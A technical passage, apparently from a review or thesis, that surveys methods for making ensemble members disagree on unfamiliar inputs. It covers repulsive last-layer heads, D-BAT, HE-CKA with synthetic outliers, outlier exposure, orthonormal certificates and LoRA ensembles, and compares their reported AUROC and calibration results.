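In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) tested a CKA penalty to learn more useful features rather than to improve uncertainty estimates. The image experiments used linear probing, which fits a linear classifier to the features of the frozen, trained networks. On out-of-distribution data, ensembles trained with the penalty did substantially better than ensembles whose members differed only in their random initialisation, so their joint features contained more information that a new classifier could use.

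The benefit did not carry over to language models. Yunis tried many variations of the CKA penalty, but none gave a lower loss on out-of-distribution text than ensembles with random starts. Three methods that acted on the models' outputs, including negative correlation learning, also made no significant difference. These four comparisons do not support the claim, made in the thesis's introduction to the experiments, that the benefits of diversity extend to language modelling.

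## Choosing the inputs on which members should disagree

In the example of cats on sofas and dogs on grass, the member that recognises animals and the one that recognises backgrounds disagree only about photographs that break the pattern, such as a cat on grass. A diversity penalty can tell them apart if it compares them on such a photograph. The photograph doesn't need a label, because the penalty only compares the members with each other. Whoever trains the ensemble has to choose the inputs for this comparison, known as repulsion inputs, and no choice can cover every possible image.

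| Repulsion inputs | What they need | Main risk | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Nothing extra | Members disagree about familiar inputs | Underfitting, worse calibration, or an AUROC near or below 0.5 |
| Training examples distorted until the label no longer applies | A distortion that suits the data | Members react to the distortion itself | Good detection of distorted images but not of ordinary unfamiliar ones |
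| Random points, or points at the edge of the data | Known limits for each input, or a simulator | Random images look like noise, which a deployed system rarely meets | High uncertainty on noise and little gain elsewhere |
| Unlabelled real data from elsewhere | Relevant data with few familiar objects | Members disagree only on that kind of data | Good detection for that source, but no gain or a loss on others |

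### Repulsive last-layer ensembles

In *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles*, Steger, Knoll and colleagues (2024) tested several of these options with the same network and training procedure. They wanted to know why repelling members by their outputs often does worse than a plain ensemble, even though it should work better than repelling them by their weights. They attribute the poor results to comparing outputs on training images, as D'Angelo and Fortuin had done.

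Their method starts from one trained network, a WideResNet-28-10. They replace its last layer with ten new linear layers, called heads, and freeze the rest. Each head acts as one ensemble member. With 640 features and ten classes, a head has 640 × 10 + 10 = 6,410 weights, so ten heads have 64,100, compared with about 36 million in the frozen network.

Each training step uses 128 labelled images and 128 repulsion inputs. The heads are updated as in a repulsive deep ensemble, except that the kernel compares their outputs only on the repulsion inputs. After training, the uncertainty score is the mutual information between the heads.

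Because the features are frozen, the heads can disagree on an unfamiliar image only if its features differ from those of familiar images. Suppose the network computes two features, which are (1, 0) for cats, (−1, 0) for dogs and (0, 5) for house numbers. Two heads with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) give the same scores as each other for cats and dogs, but they give 5 and −5 for house numbers. If the network instead gave a house number the same features as a cat, (1, 0), the heads could not disagree about it without also disagreeing about cats, whatever their weights.

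Steger and colleagues call this problem feature collapse. They argue that many pretrained networks largely avoid it because of data augmentation and residual connections, which pass a layer's input on alongside its output. To see how much the network matters, they trained heads on Dirty-MNIST, which mixes clear and ambiguous digits, and measured how well the heads separated ambiguous digits from three unfamiliar datasets. Repulsion on eMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters, raised the AUROC from 0.944 to 0.996 with a ResNet-18. With LeNet, an older network without residual connections, it raised the AUROC from 0.857 to 0.927, which did not make up for the weaker features.

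### Training images, whole or shuffled

The next table shows the results when Steger and colleagues repelled the heads on training images. It also includes a distortion that cuts each training image into patches and shuffles them, in two versions the paper calls "Patches-32" and "Patches-16". Shuffling keeps colours and fine textures but destroys the object's shape, so the label no longer applies. The TinyImageNet and textures columns give the AUROC for detecting those images.

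| Heads repelled on | CIFAR-10: TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10: textures | CIFAR-10: ECE | CIFAR-100: TinyImageNet | CIFAR-100: textures | CIFAR-100: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.897 | 0.899 | 0.010 | 0.825 | 0.856 | 0.036 |
| Training images | 0.448 | 0.420 | 0.057 | 0.571 | 0.515 | 0.064 |
| Patches-32 | 0.864 | 0.908 | 0.007 | 0.815 | 0.880 | 0.036 |
| Patches-16 | 0.842 | 0.874 | 0.006 | 0.812 | 0.902 | 0.037 |

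Repulsion on training images made detection worse than chance, with an AUROC below 0.5. The penalty had trained the CIFAR-10 heads to disagree about images that look like CIFAR-10, so familiar images tended to have higher uncertainty than unfamiliar ones. This failure does not show up in accuracy, which on CIFAR-100 was 80.56% with the repulsion and 80.58% without.

The damage was much smaller on Dirty-MNIST, where the AUROC for separating ambiguous digits from unfamiliar images fell only from 0.962 to 0.954. Repulsion on training images also harmed D'Angelo and Fortuin's full networks less, although their entropy scores for CIFAR-10 got worse. The collapse in the table therefore does not always happen, but the linear heads clearly show the kind of harm to expect.

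Shuffled patches had mixed effects. On Dirty-MNIST, the best version raised the same AUROC from 0.962 to 0.991. On CIFAR-100, both versions improved the detection of textures but slightly worsened the detection of TinyImageNet photographs. On CIFAR-10, Patches-16 lowered the AUROC for SVHN from 0.926 to 0.779 and for CIFAR-100 from 0.898 to 0.821. These CIFAR-10 detection results contradict Steger and colleagues' statement that label-destroying distortions achieve similar quality to unlabelled data from elsewhere. Patches improved calibration on CIFAR-10, so someone who checked only ECE would have missed the worse detection.

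Members can also be encouraged to disagree on only some of the training images. Rubinstein and Scimeca (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, identify hard examples during training and encourage disagreement on those, while the ordinary loss still trains the members to predict the labels. The method requires no outliers and little enough computation to be used on ImageNet. They report large gains in accuracy on shifted data, both for ordinary ensembles and for "model soups", which average the weights of several networks into one. They also report that an uncertainty score based on the members' diversity detects OOD images better than many existing methods.

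These gains contrast with the ImageNet results of Abe and colleagues, where rewarding disagreement on all training images made ensembles less accurate. The choice of examples may explain the difference. Members usually give the correct label a lower probability on a hard example, so their predictions can diverge with less effect on the average. But a hard example may be ambiguous or mislabelled rather than unusual. If members learn to disagree on ambiguous images, their disagreement would make aleatoric uncertainty look epistemic.

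### Random points and the edges of the data

For data with a few numerical inputs, one can sample points from the whole range of possible values. Jain, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Maximizing Overall Diversity for Improved Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Ensembles*, do this for regression. Their starting point is that a small ensemble's members can agree by chance far from the training data, which makes an unsupported prediction look certain. Their loss rewards the variance of the members' predictions at sampled points:

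$$L = \text{average member loss on training data} - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}_m \mu_m(x)\bigr]$$

Here μ_m(x) is the value that member m predicts, and Q is the distribution of the sampled points. They choose a uniform Q because any other choice would increase the largest possible KL divergence from the distribution of future data to Q. Suppose there are four possible inputs, and future data might follow any distribution over them. If Q is uniform, the divergence is largest when all future data fall on one input, and it is then ln 4, or 1.39. If Q instead gives one input a probability of 0.1, all future data might fall on that input, and the divergence would then be ln 10, or 2.30.

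No targets constrain the members' predictions away from the data, so the reward for disagreement could grow without limit if predictions were unbounded. Jain and colleagues assume that the targets lie in a bounded range, and the networks in their one-dimensional example end in a sigmoid, which bounds the output. They advise using the largest reward weight γ that does not worsen the loss on held-out data.

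They also tried three variants. One rewards variance on the training examples only, much like negative correlation learning. Another gives more weight to sampled points far from the current training batch. The third moves each sampled point one step towards lower variance before applying the reward, so that training concentrates on places where the members agree too much. This step can double the computing time.

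Jain and colleagues tested the approach on 38 datasets of protein–DNA binding, nine standard tabular datasets and a set of face photographs. They report significantly better predictions and calibration on OOD examples, with no loss on familiar ones. The approach also helped in Bayesian optimisation, where an algorithm uses uncertainty to decide which experiment to try next. These are regression tasks in which the ensemble still has to make a good prediction for the unfamiliar input, so the results are little evidence of how well the method would detect unfamiliar photographs.

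The worst-case argument is much less useful for photographs. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and drawing each at random almost always produces something that looks like static. The uniform distribution treats every possible image as equally important, although a camera will never produce most of them. Steger and colleagues included noise images among their repulsion inputs for CIFAR-10. With all four networks they tried, the heads detected noise perfectly but were worse than heads without repulsion at detecting CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, SVHN and photographs of places.

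Another option is to stay close to the training data. In 2020, Maxime Wabartha and colleagues proposed adding noise to training inputs and using the results as "repulsive locations", where the members should move away from a reference network g that is trained beforehand. As Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, the loss for member i is

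$$\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}(f_i(x) - y)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{|X'|}\sum_{x \in X'} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|f_i(x) - g(x)\|^2}{2\delta^2}\right)$$

where X contains the training inputs and X′ the repulsive locations. The second term is at most λ and fades once a member is far enough from g, so it cannot drive predictions to infinity as a reward for variance can. But it compares each member only with g. If g predicts 0 and two members both predict 1, both have moved away from g and yet they agree perfectly. Random starting weights make this less likely, but the loss does not prevent it.

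#### Repulsive locations in robot control

Danesh and colleagues adapted the idea to robots that learn in simulation. Their ensemble consists of critics, networks that estimate how much future reward a robot will collect if it takes action a in state s. They record one dataset in the ordinary simulator and a second in a simulator with altered physics, such as a heavier robot or a different friction coefficient. The second dataset provides the repulsive locations, which are more relevant than random points because each one is a situation the robot could encounter.

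A critic normally learns by matching its estimate Q(s, a) to the reward it has just received, r, plus its discounted estimate for the next state and action. This sum is the Bellman target. On the ordinary data, each critic learns to match its target. On the altered data, it learns to miss it, through the penalty

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\bigl(Q_i(s,a) - [\,r + \gamma Q_i(s',a')\,]\bigr)^2}{2\delta^2}\right)$$

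where γ is now the discount factor. Using the target removes the need for a separately trained reference network. However, the penalty contains only one critic, so it rewards error rather than disagreement. If two critics both have a target of 5 and both predict 6, each has missed its target, but their variance is zero. Disagreement arises only if the critics err in different ways. Danesh and colleagues keep the penalty at about 10% of the total loss.

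In tests with a simulated four-legged robot, the robot was made heavier in stages, up to ten times its normal mass, and the critics were retrained at each stage. The critics' variance separated familiar masses from unfamiliar ones at every stage, while two competing methods based on diverse critics did so only at some stages.

They then used the variance to decide whether a control policy was ready for a real four-legged robot, ANYmal-D. They recorded ten runs of a safe default policy on the robot and computed the critics' variance on these recordings. After training with up to 1 kg added to or removed from the robot's body, the variance was above the threshold, so they did not deploy the new policy. They widened the range to 3 kg and continued training, which brought the variance below the threshold. The policy then completed 60-second trials on three surfaces, even with a 3 kg payload.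 Only the approved policy was run, so the trials don't show whether the rejected one would have failed. The method also needs recordings from the real robot and changes only one physical property at a time.

### Unlabelled data from elsewhere

For photographs, real images from another source are an obvious choice of repulsion inputs. Steger and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 heads with each of five such datasets and tested them on all five. The table shows the AUROC for some combinations. The repulsion inputs came from the training part of each dataset, so when the repulsion and test images share a dataset, the AUROC measures how well the heads detect new images from a source already used for repulsion.

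| Heads repelled on | CIFAR-100 | Places | Textures | SVHN | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.897 | 0.910 | 0.899 | 0.924 | 0.978 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.919 | 0.915 | 0.941 | 0.963 | 0.985 |
| Textures | 0.894 | 0.894 | 0.957 | 0.956 | 0.985 |
| SVHN | 0.868 | 0.833 | 0.888 | 0.991 | 0.931 |
| Noise | 0.857 | 0.857 | 0.905 | 0.891 | 1.000 |

Training the heads to disagree on CIFAR-100 improved detection on every test set. Using SVHN instead raised the AUROC for SVHN to 0.991 but lowered it for every other set, so these heads would have looked excellent if tested only on SVHN. Variety probably matters, since CIFAR-100 contains a hundred kinds of object photographed in many settings, while SVHN contains only digits. Resemblance to the familiar data may also matter, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

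Even a varied set did not improve detection of every kind of out-of-distribution image. For heads trained on CIFAR-100, repulsion on TinyImageNet raised the AUROC from 0.859 to 0.943 for SVHN and from 0.856 to 0.904 for textures, but only from 0.825 to 0.826 for new TinyImageNet images. Some of these new images show the same kinds of object as CIFAR-100, and the frozen features may not distinguish the others well enough.

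On CIFAR-100, the heads also had higher AUROCs than a plain ensemble of five full networks, which reached 0.823 on SVHN. But both were scored by mutual information, which may not be the best score for the plain ensemble. A single network scored by entropy reached 0.840. The plain ensemble was also more accurate than the heads (83.3% compared with 80.5%) and better calibrated. On CIFAR-10, it detected SVHN slightly better than the heads repelled on CIFAR-100, with an AUROC of 0.970 compared with 0.963. The advantage of the heads is that they take little compute to train.

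#### Agreeing on the training data and disagreeing elsewhere

*Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) uses unlabelled data to make whole networks rely on different cues. It aims to counter simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient-based training to pick the simplest cue that predicts the label. For example, if the background of a photo is easier to recognise than the animal in it, all members may rely on the background, whatever their starting weights.

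Their method, D-BAT, trains the first network normally. The second fits the same training data, but also minimises an agreement term on the unlabelled images. With two classes, 0 and 1, the term for one image is

$$A = -\ln\bigl(p_1(0)\,p_2(1) + p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\bigr)$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the two networks' probabilities. The expression in brackets is the chance that the networks would give different answers if each drew its label at random from its own probabilities. Suppose the first network looks at the background and says with probability 0.9 that a cat on grass is a dog.

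| Second network's probability of "dog" | Chance of different answers | Agreement term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 1.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.20 |

The term is lowest when the second network confidently predicts "cat". The network could do this and still fit the training photographs by switching to recognising the animal. If the first network gives both classes 0.5, the chance of different answers is 0.5 whatever the second network predicts, so the term doesn't favour either class. With more than two classes, D-BAT treats the first network's top class as one class and all the others together as the second.

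Pagliardini and colleagues justify the term by assuming that some function classifies both the training data and the new data correctly. Because this function fits the training data, the first network's error on the new data can't exceed its largest disagreement there with any function that fits the training data. They estimate this worst case by searching for a second network that fits the training data and disagrees with the first as much as possible on the new data. Training both networks at once proved unstable, so they train them one after the other.

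In a simplified setting, they prove that the method leads the networks to use different features. They also report that in experiments it reduced reliance on misleading cues and improved uncertainty estimates and OOD detection. The main weakness is that a large network can satisfy the agreement term more easily without learning anything new about cats. If the unlabelled images have a recognisable style, the second network can learn to detect the style and reverse its answer. It would then disagree with the first network only on images from that source, like the heads repelled on SVHN. And if the unlabelled images include ordinary cats on sofas, the agreement term rewards the second network for getting them wrong.

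### Synthetic outliers in HE-CKA

Collecting suitable outliers takes effort, so Smerkous and colleagues generate them. About 30–40% are training images altered by a random sequence of blurs, stretches, changes of perspective, erasures, noise and colour inversions. The rest are made without photographs, by combining lines, grids and several kinds of random noise, including Perlin noise, which produces smooth, cloud-like patterns. In colour images, each channel often gets its own pattern. Smerkous and colleagues argue that these images do not have to resemble the familiar data, because members should be unsure about obviously strange inputs.

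For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each training batch includes 48 synthetic outliers. HE-CKA, the penalty on similar features, acts separately on the familiar images and on the outliers. For classifiers, a further term increases the entropy of the predictions on outliers:

$$L = \text{average member loss} + \gamma_{\text{ID}} E_{\text{ID}} + \gamma_{\text{OOD}} E_{\text{OOD}} - \beta H_{\text{OOD}}$$

E is the HE-CKA energy and H is the entropy. On CIFAR, γ_ID was 0.5, while γ_OOD and β were 0.75, so the penalty is weaker on in-distribution images than on outliers, to protect accuracy.

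Using outliers improved detection far more than feature repulsion on training images did. The table gives the AUROC of predictive entropy for ensembles of five ResNet-18s.

| Training data | OOD data | Plain ensemble | HE-CKA | HE-CKA with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.9618 | 0.9671 | 0.9986 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.8962 | 0.9117 | 0.9944 |
| TinyImageNet | SVHN | 0.8981 | 0.9265 | 0.9931 |
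| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.6685 | 0.7213 | 0.8156 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 0.6733 | 0.7168 | 0.8764 |
| TinyImageNet | Textures | 0.6896 | 0.7069 | 0.9094 |

Compared with the plain ensemble, accuracy fell by 0.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 1.2 on CIFAR-100 and 1.1 on TinyImageNet. ECE was lower on all three.

The synthetic images contain no house numbers, so the near-perfect results on SVHN mean that something the members learned from noise and broken photographs carried over to real images. The gain on textures may be due more to resemblance, since grids and cloud-like noise look somewhat like some textures. CIFAR-10 remained the hardest set for the TinyImageNet ensemble to detect. TinyImageNet also contains cats, dogs and cars, so many CIFAR-10 images are unfamiliar only in style.

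Differences in method may explain why these results seem to contradict those of Steger and colleagues, whose heads became worse at detecting most photographs after repulsion on noise. Smerkous and colleagues train the whole network, so its features can change in response to the outliers. They use distorted photographs as well as noise. They also reward entropy directly, which could improve detection even if the members didn't become more diverse.

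### Outlier exposure without an ensemble

The entropy term closely resembles an earlier method that works with a single network. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, add a second loss, computed on a set of outliers, to the ordinary one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D_{\text{in}}}\Bigl[\mathcal{L}(f(x), y) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D_{\text{out}}}\bigl[\mathcal{L}_{\text{OE}}(f(x'), f(x), y)\bigr]\Bigr]$$

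For a classifier, the second loss pushes the prediction on each outlier towards equal probabilities for all classes, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains. The training and test outliers do not overlap, and Hendrycks and colleagues found that what the network learned from the training outliers carried over to new kinds of outlier.

A single network can detect outliers from the entropy of its predictions if it gives every class equal probability on outliers and predicts confidently on in-distribution inputs. With ten classes, equal probabilities have an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30, while a confident prediction has an entropy close to zero. This method does not depend on diversity, so an ensemble of identical copies of the network would detect outliers just as well, even though its members would have collapsed to the same function.

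The entropy term in HE-CKA can have the same effect. Smerkous and colleagues do not specify whether it uses each member's entropy or that of the averaged prediction, but both reach the same maximum if every member assigns equal probability to all classes, in which case the members agree perfectly. The term can thus work against the disagreement that the repulsion is meant to produce.

Only part of the gain in the table can therefore count as evidence for diversity. HE-CKA without outliers accounts for between 8% (textures) and 36% (CIFAR-10) of the total improvement over the plain ensemble, depending on the OOD set. The rest combines the effects of the outliers, the entropy term and the repulsion on outliers. Diversity may have contributed to it, but the results don't show how much. A run with the outliers and the entropy term but no repulsion would help separate these effects, but the paper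 does not include one.

Mutual information is zero when members agree, so it can reveal disagreement but not whether repulsion caused it. In a separate test with smaller networks trained on CIFAR-10, the version with outliers reached an AUROC of 0.966 on SVHN by mutual information, so its members did disagree about house numbers. Even without repulsion, the entropy term could produce this disagreement by making some members unsure about a house number while others remain confident.

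The last-layer ensembles of Steger and colleagues give cleaner evidence. They have no entropy term and use mutual information as the score, so their gains come from disagreement between the heads. Disagreement may also have an advantage over outlier exposure on data like Dirty-MNIST, where a single network's entropy separated ambiguous digits from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only 0.761, compared with 0.995 for the mutual information of heads repelled on eMNIST. However, the single network was trained without outliers, and Steger and colleagues did not train one with outlier exposure on the same eMNIST images. It therefore remains unclear whether making the heads disagree on outliers works better than training one network to give uncertain predictions on them.

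## Keeping several output heads different on one shared network

Most of the computation in a deep ensemble happens before the output layer, and every member repeats it. The heads that Steger and colleagues trained to repel one another on outliers instead share one network, which processes each image only once, however many heads there are. Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, found that such repulsive heads had the fastest inference of the methods he compared, which included deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. But all the heads work from the same features, so they have fewer ways to differ than separate networks do.

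### Head collapse and feature collapse

In *head collapse*, the heads compute nearly the same function of the features. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (Gillis and Spadon, 2026) attributes this to the gradients that heads share through the main network, but in most of its experiments that network is frozen and receives no gradients. A simpler explanation for the frozen case is that the classification loss of a linear head on fixed features is convex. It has no separate local minima, so heads with different starting weights move towards the same solution. When Gillis and Spadon trained 32 heads on a small convolutional network, the average absolute cosine between two heads' weight vectors was 0.963, meaning the vectors were almost parallel.

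Feature collapse happens in the shared network, before the output heads, so no penalty on the heads can undo it. The output heads used by Steger and colleagues have the same limitation. A full ensemble has a better chance of detecting an unfamiliar image, because if features collapse in one member, another may still represent the image differently.

### Orthonormal certificates

One way to use several linear units on frozen features does not need labels. Natasa Tagasovska and David Lopez-Paz introduced orthonormal certificates in 2019. A certificate is a direction in feature space along which familiar images have values close to zero. If φ(x) is the feature vector of image x and the columns of C are the K certificates, training minimises

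$$\mathbb{E}\,\|C^\top\varphi(x)\|^2 + \lambda\,\|C^\top C - I\|^2$$

The first term pushes the certificates' outputs on familiar images towards zero. On its own, it would shrink every certificate to zero, so the second term keeps each certificate at length 1 and at right angles to the others. The uncertainty score is the length of Cᵀφ(x), which should be large when an image has features that familiar images lack.

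The score also grows with the length of the feature vector φ(x). Suppose familiar images lie near the first axis and the only certificate is (0, 1). A familiar image with features (10, 0.5) then scores 0.5, while an unfamiliar one with features (0.3, 0.3) scores 0.3. Gillis and Spadon divide the score by the length of φ(x), which changes the scores to 0.05 and 0.71, so the unfamiliar image correctly scores higher.

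This division raised the AUROC for near-OOD images by 0.16 to 0.18 on each of four networks. Its effect on far-OOD images varied, raising the AUROC from 0.677 to 0.872 on a ResNet-18 but lowering it from 0.794 to 0.300 on a WideResNet-10-4, where long feature vectors had distinguished the house numbers. Gillis and Spadon also tried taking the larger of the two standardised scores. They write that this never ranks images the wrong way round, but their results include an AUROC of 0.389 for house numbers on the small network.

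The number of certificates has to stay well below the number of features. If the two are equal, the certificates span the whole space and the original score is just the length of the feature vector. On handwritten digits with 128 features, raising the number of certificates from 32 to 128 lowered the near-OOD AUROC from 0.866 to 0.139.

### Penalising similar weights

Gillis and Spadon apply the same idea to classifier heads by adding a penalty on the cosines between their weight vectors:

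$$\text{penalty} = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos^2\theta_{ij}$$

Here θᵢⱼ is the angle between the weight vectors of heads i and j, so the penalty is the average squared cosine over all pairs of heads. They first tested the penalty on the small network and the WideResNet-10-4. They trained both on only five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer), and used the other five as near-OOD data and SVHN as far-OOD data. The near-OOD test is hard because dogs resemble cats and lorries resemble cars. Each result is an average over ten random seeds, with mutual information as the score.

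On the small network, the penalty turned the heads from almost parallel to almost perpendicular, raising weight diversity (1 minus the average absolute cosine) from 0.037 to 0.981. Detection hardly changed, with near-OOD AUROC rising from 0.646 to 0.656 and far-OOD AUROC falling from 0.697 to 0.685.

For example, suppose there is one feature, x, and two classes. Head A multiplies x by 0 to score "cat" and by 2 to score "dog", while head B multiplies it by −2 and 0. Their weight vectors, (0, 2) and (−2, 0), are perpendicular. But the probabilities depend only on the difference between the two class scores, which is 2x for both heads, so A and B make identical predictions for every image.

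Better networks benefited more. On the WideResNet-10-4, near-OOD AUROC rose from 0.746 to 0.771 and far-OOD AUROC from 0.845 to 0.869. A ResNet-18 trained on all ten classes gained about 0.03 on both measures. Perpendicular weights can therefore improve OOD detection, but they do not guarantee that the heads make different predictions.

### Penalising similar activations

The covariance last-layer ensemble gives each head an extra layer, whose outputs form a short list of numbers called an embedding. The head computes its class scores from this embedding. Gillis and Spadon place the embeddings of all K heads side by side in a matrix Z, with one row for each of the N images in a batch, subtract the column averages, and penalise

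$$\Omega_{\text{cov}}(Z) = \frac{1}{KD}\left\|\frac{1}{N}Z^\top Z - I\right\|^2$$

where D is the length of one embedding. The penalty is zero when every embedding value has a variance of 1 and is uncorrelated with every other value. For two heads with one value each and variance 1, it is 1 if the values are always equal and 0 if they are uncorrelated. It is also 1 if they are always opposite, so a head can't escape by flipping a sign.

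Like CKA, the penalty compares members on training images, so it cannot distinguish cues that always occur together there. It also does not act directly on the predictions, and the last layer can ignore part of an embedding. On handwritten digits, however, it raised the variance of the heads' predictions about sixfold and the near-OOD AUROC from 0.888 to 0.944. Penalising the weights of the embedding layer instead had almost no effect, because the layer above could undo the change.

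The next comparison uses two stronger networks, ResNet-18 and WideResNet-28-10, both trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes. Each ensemble has 32 heads. For ResNet-18, the near-OOD sets are CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and the far-OOD sets are SVHN, MNIST and textures. For WideResNet-28-10, the OOD sets are CIFAR-100 and SVHN.

| Heads | ResNet-18, near | ResNet-18, far | ResNet-18, ECE | WideResNet, near | WideResNet, far | WideResNet, ECE |
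|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, no penalty | 0.725 | 0.758 | 0.047 | 0.870 | 0.899 | 0.032 |
| One layer, weight penalty | 0.843 | 0.892 | 0.044 | 0.878 | 0.922 | 0.029 |
| Two layers, activation penalty | 0.858 | 0.912 | 0.008 | 0.881 | 0.946 | 0.034 |

Compared with the weight penalty, the activation penalty improved far-OOD detection on both networks. Near-OOD detection and calibration improved only on ResNet-18. On WideResNet-28-10, near-OOD detection was unchanged and calibration got slightly worse. The extra layer did not cause the improvements, since two-layer heads without the penalty (top row) did worse than either alternative.

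The lead over the weight penalty may partly reflect tuning. Gillis and Spadon set the strength of the activation penalty to 0.5, where detection peaked on both digits and photographs, but used a fixed strength for the weight penalty. Performance depends heavily on this setting. At a strength of 4, the ResNet-18 heads were still diverse, but their AUROC fell to 0.765 for near-OOD and 0.833 for far-OOD images, and ECE rose to 0.206. The ten repeats on these two networks retrained only the heads, so the small reported variation doesn't show how well the method would work on another trained copy of the same network.

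### Compared with ten networks, and with one

Gillis and Spadon write that the activation penalty recovers much of the diversity and calibration of a deep ensemble while using only one network. The evidence comes from experiments with the small network on the five-class version of CIFAR-10, using either ten heads or ten separate networks. Prediction variance is the variance of the members' probabilities on familiar images.

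| Method | Prediction variance (thousandths) | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | – | 0.623 | 0.723 | 0.119 |
| Heads, weight penalty | 0.05 | 0.644 | 0.679 | 0.135 |
| Heads, activation penalty | 9.3 | 0.591 | 0.605 | 0.090 |
| Deep ensemble | 22.1 | 0.666 | 0.672 | 0.035 |

The heads with the activation penalty had about 42% of the deep ensemble's variance, and their ECE was a little less than halfway from the weight-penalised heads' ECE to the deep ensemble's. But they detected outliers worse than every other method in the table, including a single network scored by its confidence. The weight-penalised heads disagreed only about 1/170 as much and still detected outliers better. Even tiny disagreements can give a high AUROC if they are larger on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones.

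On handwritten digits, the activation penalty produced about twice the variance of a deep ensemble, again without better detection. The penalty did improve detection on ResNet-18 and WideResNet-28-10, but those comparisons did not include a deep ensemble, so it is unknown how close the heads come to a full ensemble there.

Standard detectors that need only one network are a harder baseline to beat. The next table compares them with the heads on the same frozen ResNet-18. It reports the false-positive rate at the threshold that gives a 95% true-positive rate, and lower is better.

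| Detector | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC | Near-OOD false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the top class | 0.859 | 0.909 | 0.531 |
| Distance to similar training images | 0.887 | 0.934 | 0.430 |
| Certificates, divided by feature length | 0.807 | 0.906 | 0.681 |
| 32 heads, weight penalty | 0.843 | 0.892 | 0.769 |
| 32 heads, activation penalty | 0.858 | 0.912 | 0.663 |

The best ensemble of 32 heads had nearly the same AUROC as the ordinary classifier's confidence, and a higher false-positive rate on near-OOD images. The strongest detector measures how far an image's features are from those of its 50th nearest training image. Unlike the heads, it has to store and search the features of all 50,000 training images, and it gives no class probabilities. Gillis and Spadon acknowledge that it detects outliers better than the heads do. For someone who only wants to detect outliers,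 these results give little reason to train diverse heads.

### How far better features help

Gillis and Spadon attribute the mixed results to the quality of the shared features. In their view, the activation penalty makes heads diverse on any network, but diversity improves detection only if the features separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

Some methods try to prevent feature collapse by controlling distances. For any two different images u and v, they keep the distance between the features, relative to the distance between the images, within two limits a and b:

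$$a \le \frac{\|\varphi(u)-\varphi(v)\|}{\|u-v\|} \le b$$

The lower bound stops the network from giving two different images the same features, and residual connections help enforce it. The upper bound stops a small change in an image from changing the features too much. Spectral normalisation helps enforce this by limiting how much each layer can stretch its input.

Adding both to the small network raised the far-OOD AUROC from 0.676 to 0.737 for heads with the weight penalty and from 0.544 to 0.628 for heads with the activation penalty. Accuracy also rose, from 80.2% to 84.0%, so the gain in AUROC may come from a better classifier rather than from controlled distances. Adversarial training also makes a network less sensitive to small changes in an image, but on three WideResNet-28-10s it lowered accuracy from 95.0% to between 87.4% and 89.7%, and the far-OOD AUROC of heads with the activation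 penalty from 0.946 to between 0.893 and 0.919.

Detection thus followed accuracy more closely than smoothness. But Gillis and Spadon have no separate measure of feature quality, so their explanation is hard to test. On text features from DistilBERT, a small language model, the activation penalty had a lower near-OOD AUROC than the weight penalty (0.752 compared with 0.773), and they again attribute this to the raw features without testing those features independently.

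### Low-rank adapters on large pretrained models

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lets ensemble members differ in their features as well as their outputs, with little extra memory. It freezes a pretrained weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, for each member, so that the member's layer uses W₀ + BA. If W₀ is 4,096 × 4,096, it has 16.8 million weights, while B and A with a rank of 8 have 65,536 in total. Members with adapters throughout the network each need their own pass through it, whereas output heads can share one.

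Members still share all of the pretraining, which limits how much they differ. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured this limit with language models of up to 170 million parameters. They trained pairs of models together for part of the run, then gave each the remaining text in a different order. Their measure of disagreement is the amount by which averaging the members' log probabilities lowers the loss. If b is the amount of shared training and T is the total, the fraction of disagreement lost, compared with fully independent runs, was approximately

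$$0.857\left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445}$$

Sharing half of the training therefore reduces disagreement by about 63%. When the shared checkpoint was taken 62.5% of the way through training, pairs of LoRA adapters disagreed only a quarter to half as much as pairs of models that continued from it with all their weights free to change. Even adapters with a rank half the width of the network disagreed less than half as much as those models. These models are tiny by current standards, and adapters on a large pretrained model usually share a far greater part of their training.

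Several choices affect how different the adapters become. *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* (2023) found that random starting weights and the order of the data both contribute to diversity, and that stopping early or holding members close to the pretrained model can remove the benefit of ensembling. *POETS* (2026), which puts LoRA heads on the last layer of one language model, increased disagreement by raising the rank from 16 to 256. Giving each head its own random weighting of the training examples also helped. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had found that resampling the data made full networks worse, but heads on a shared model have fewer other sources of diversity.

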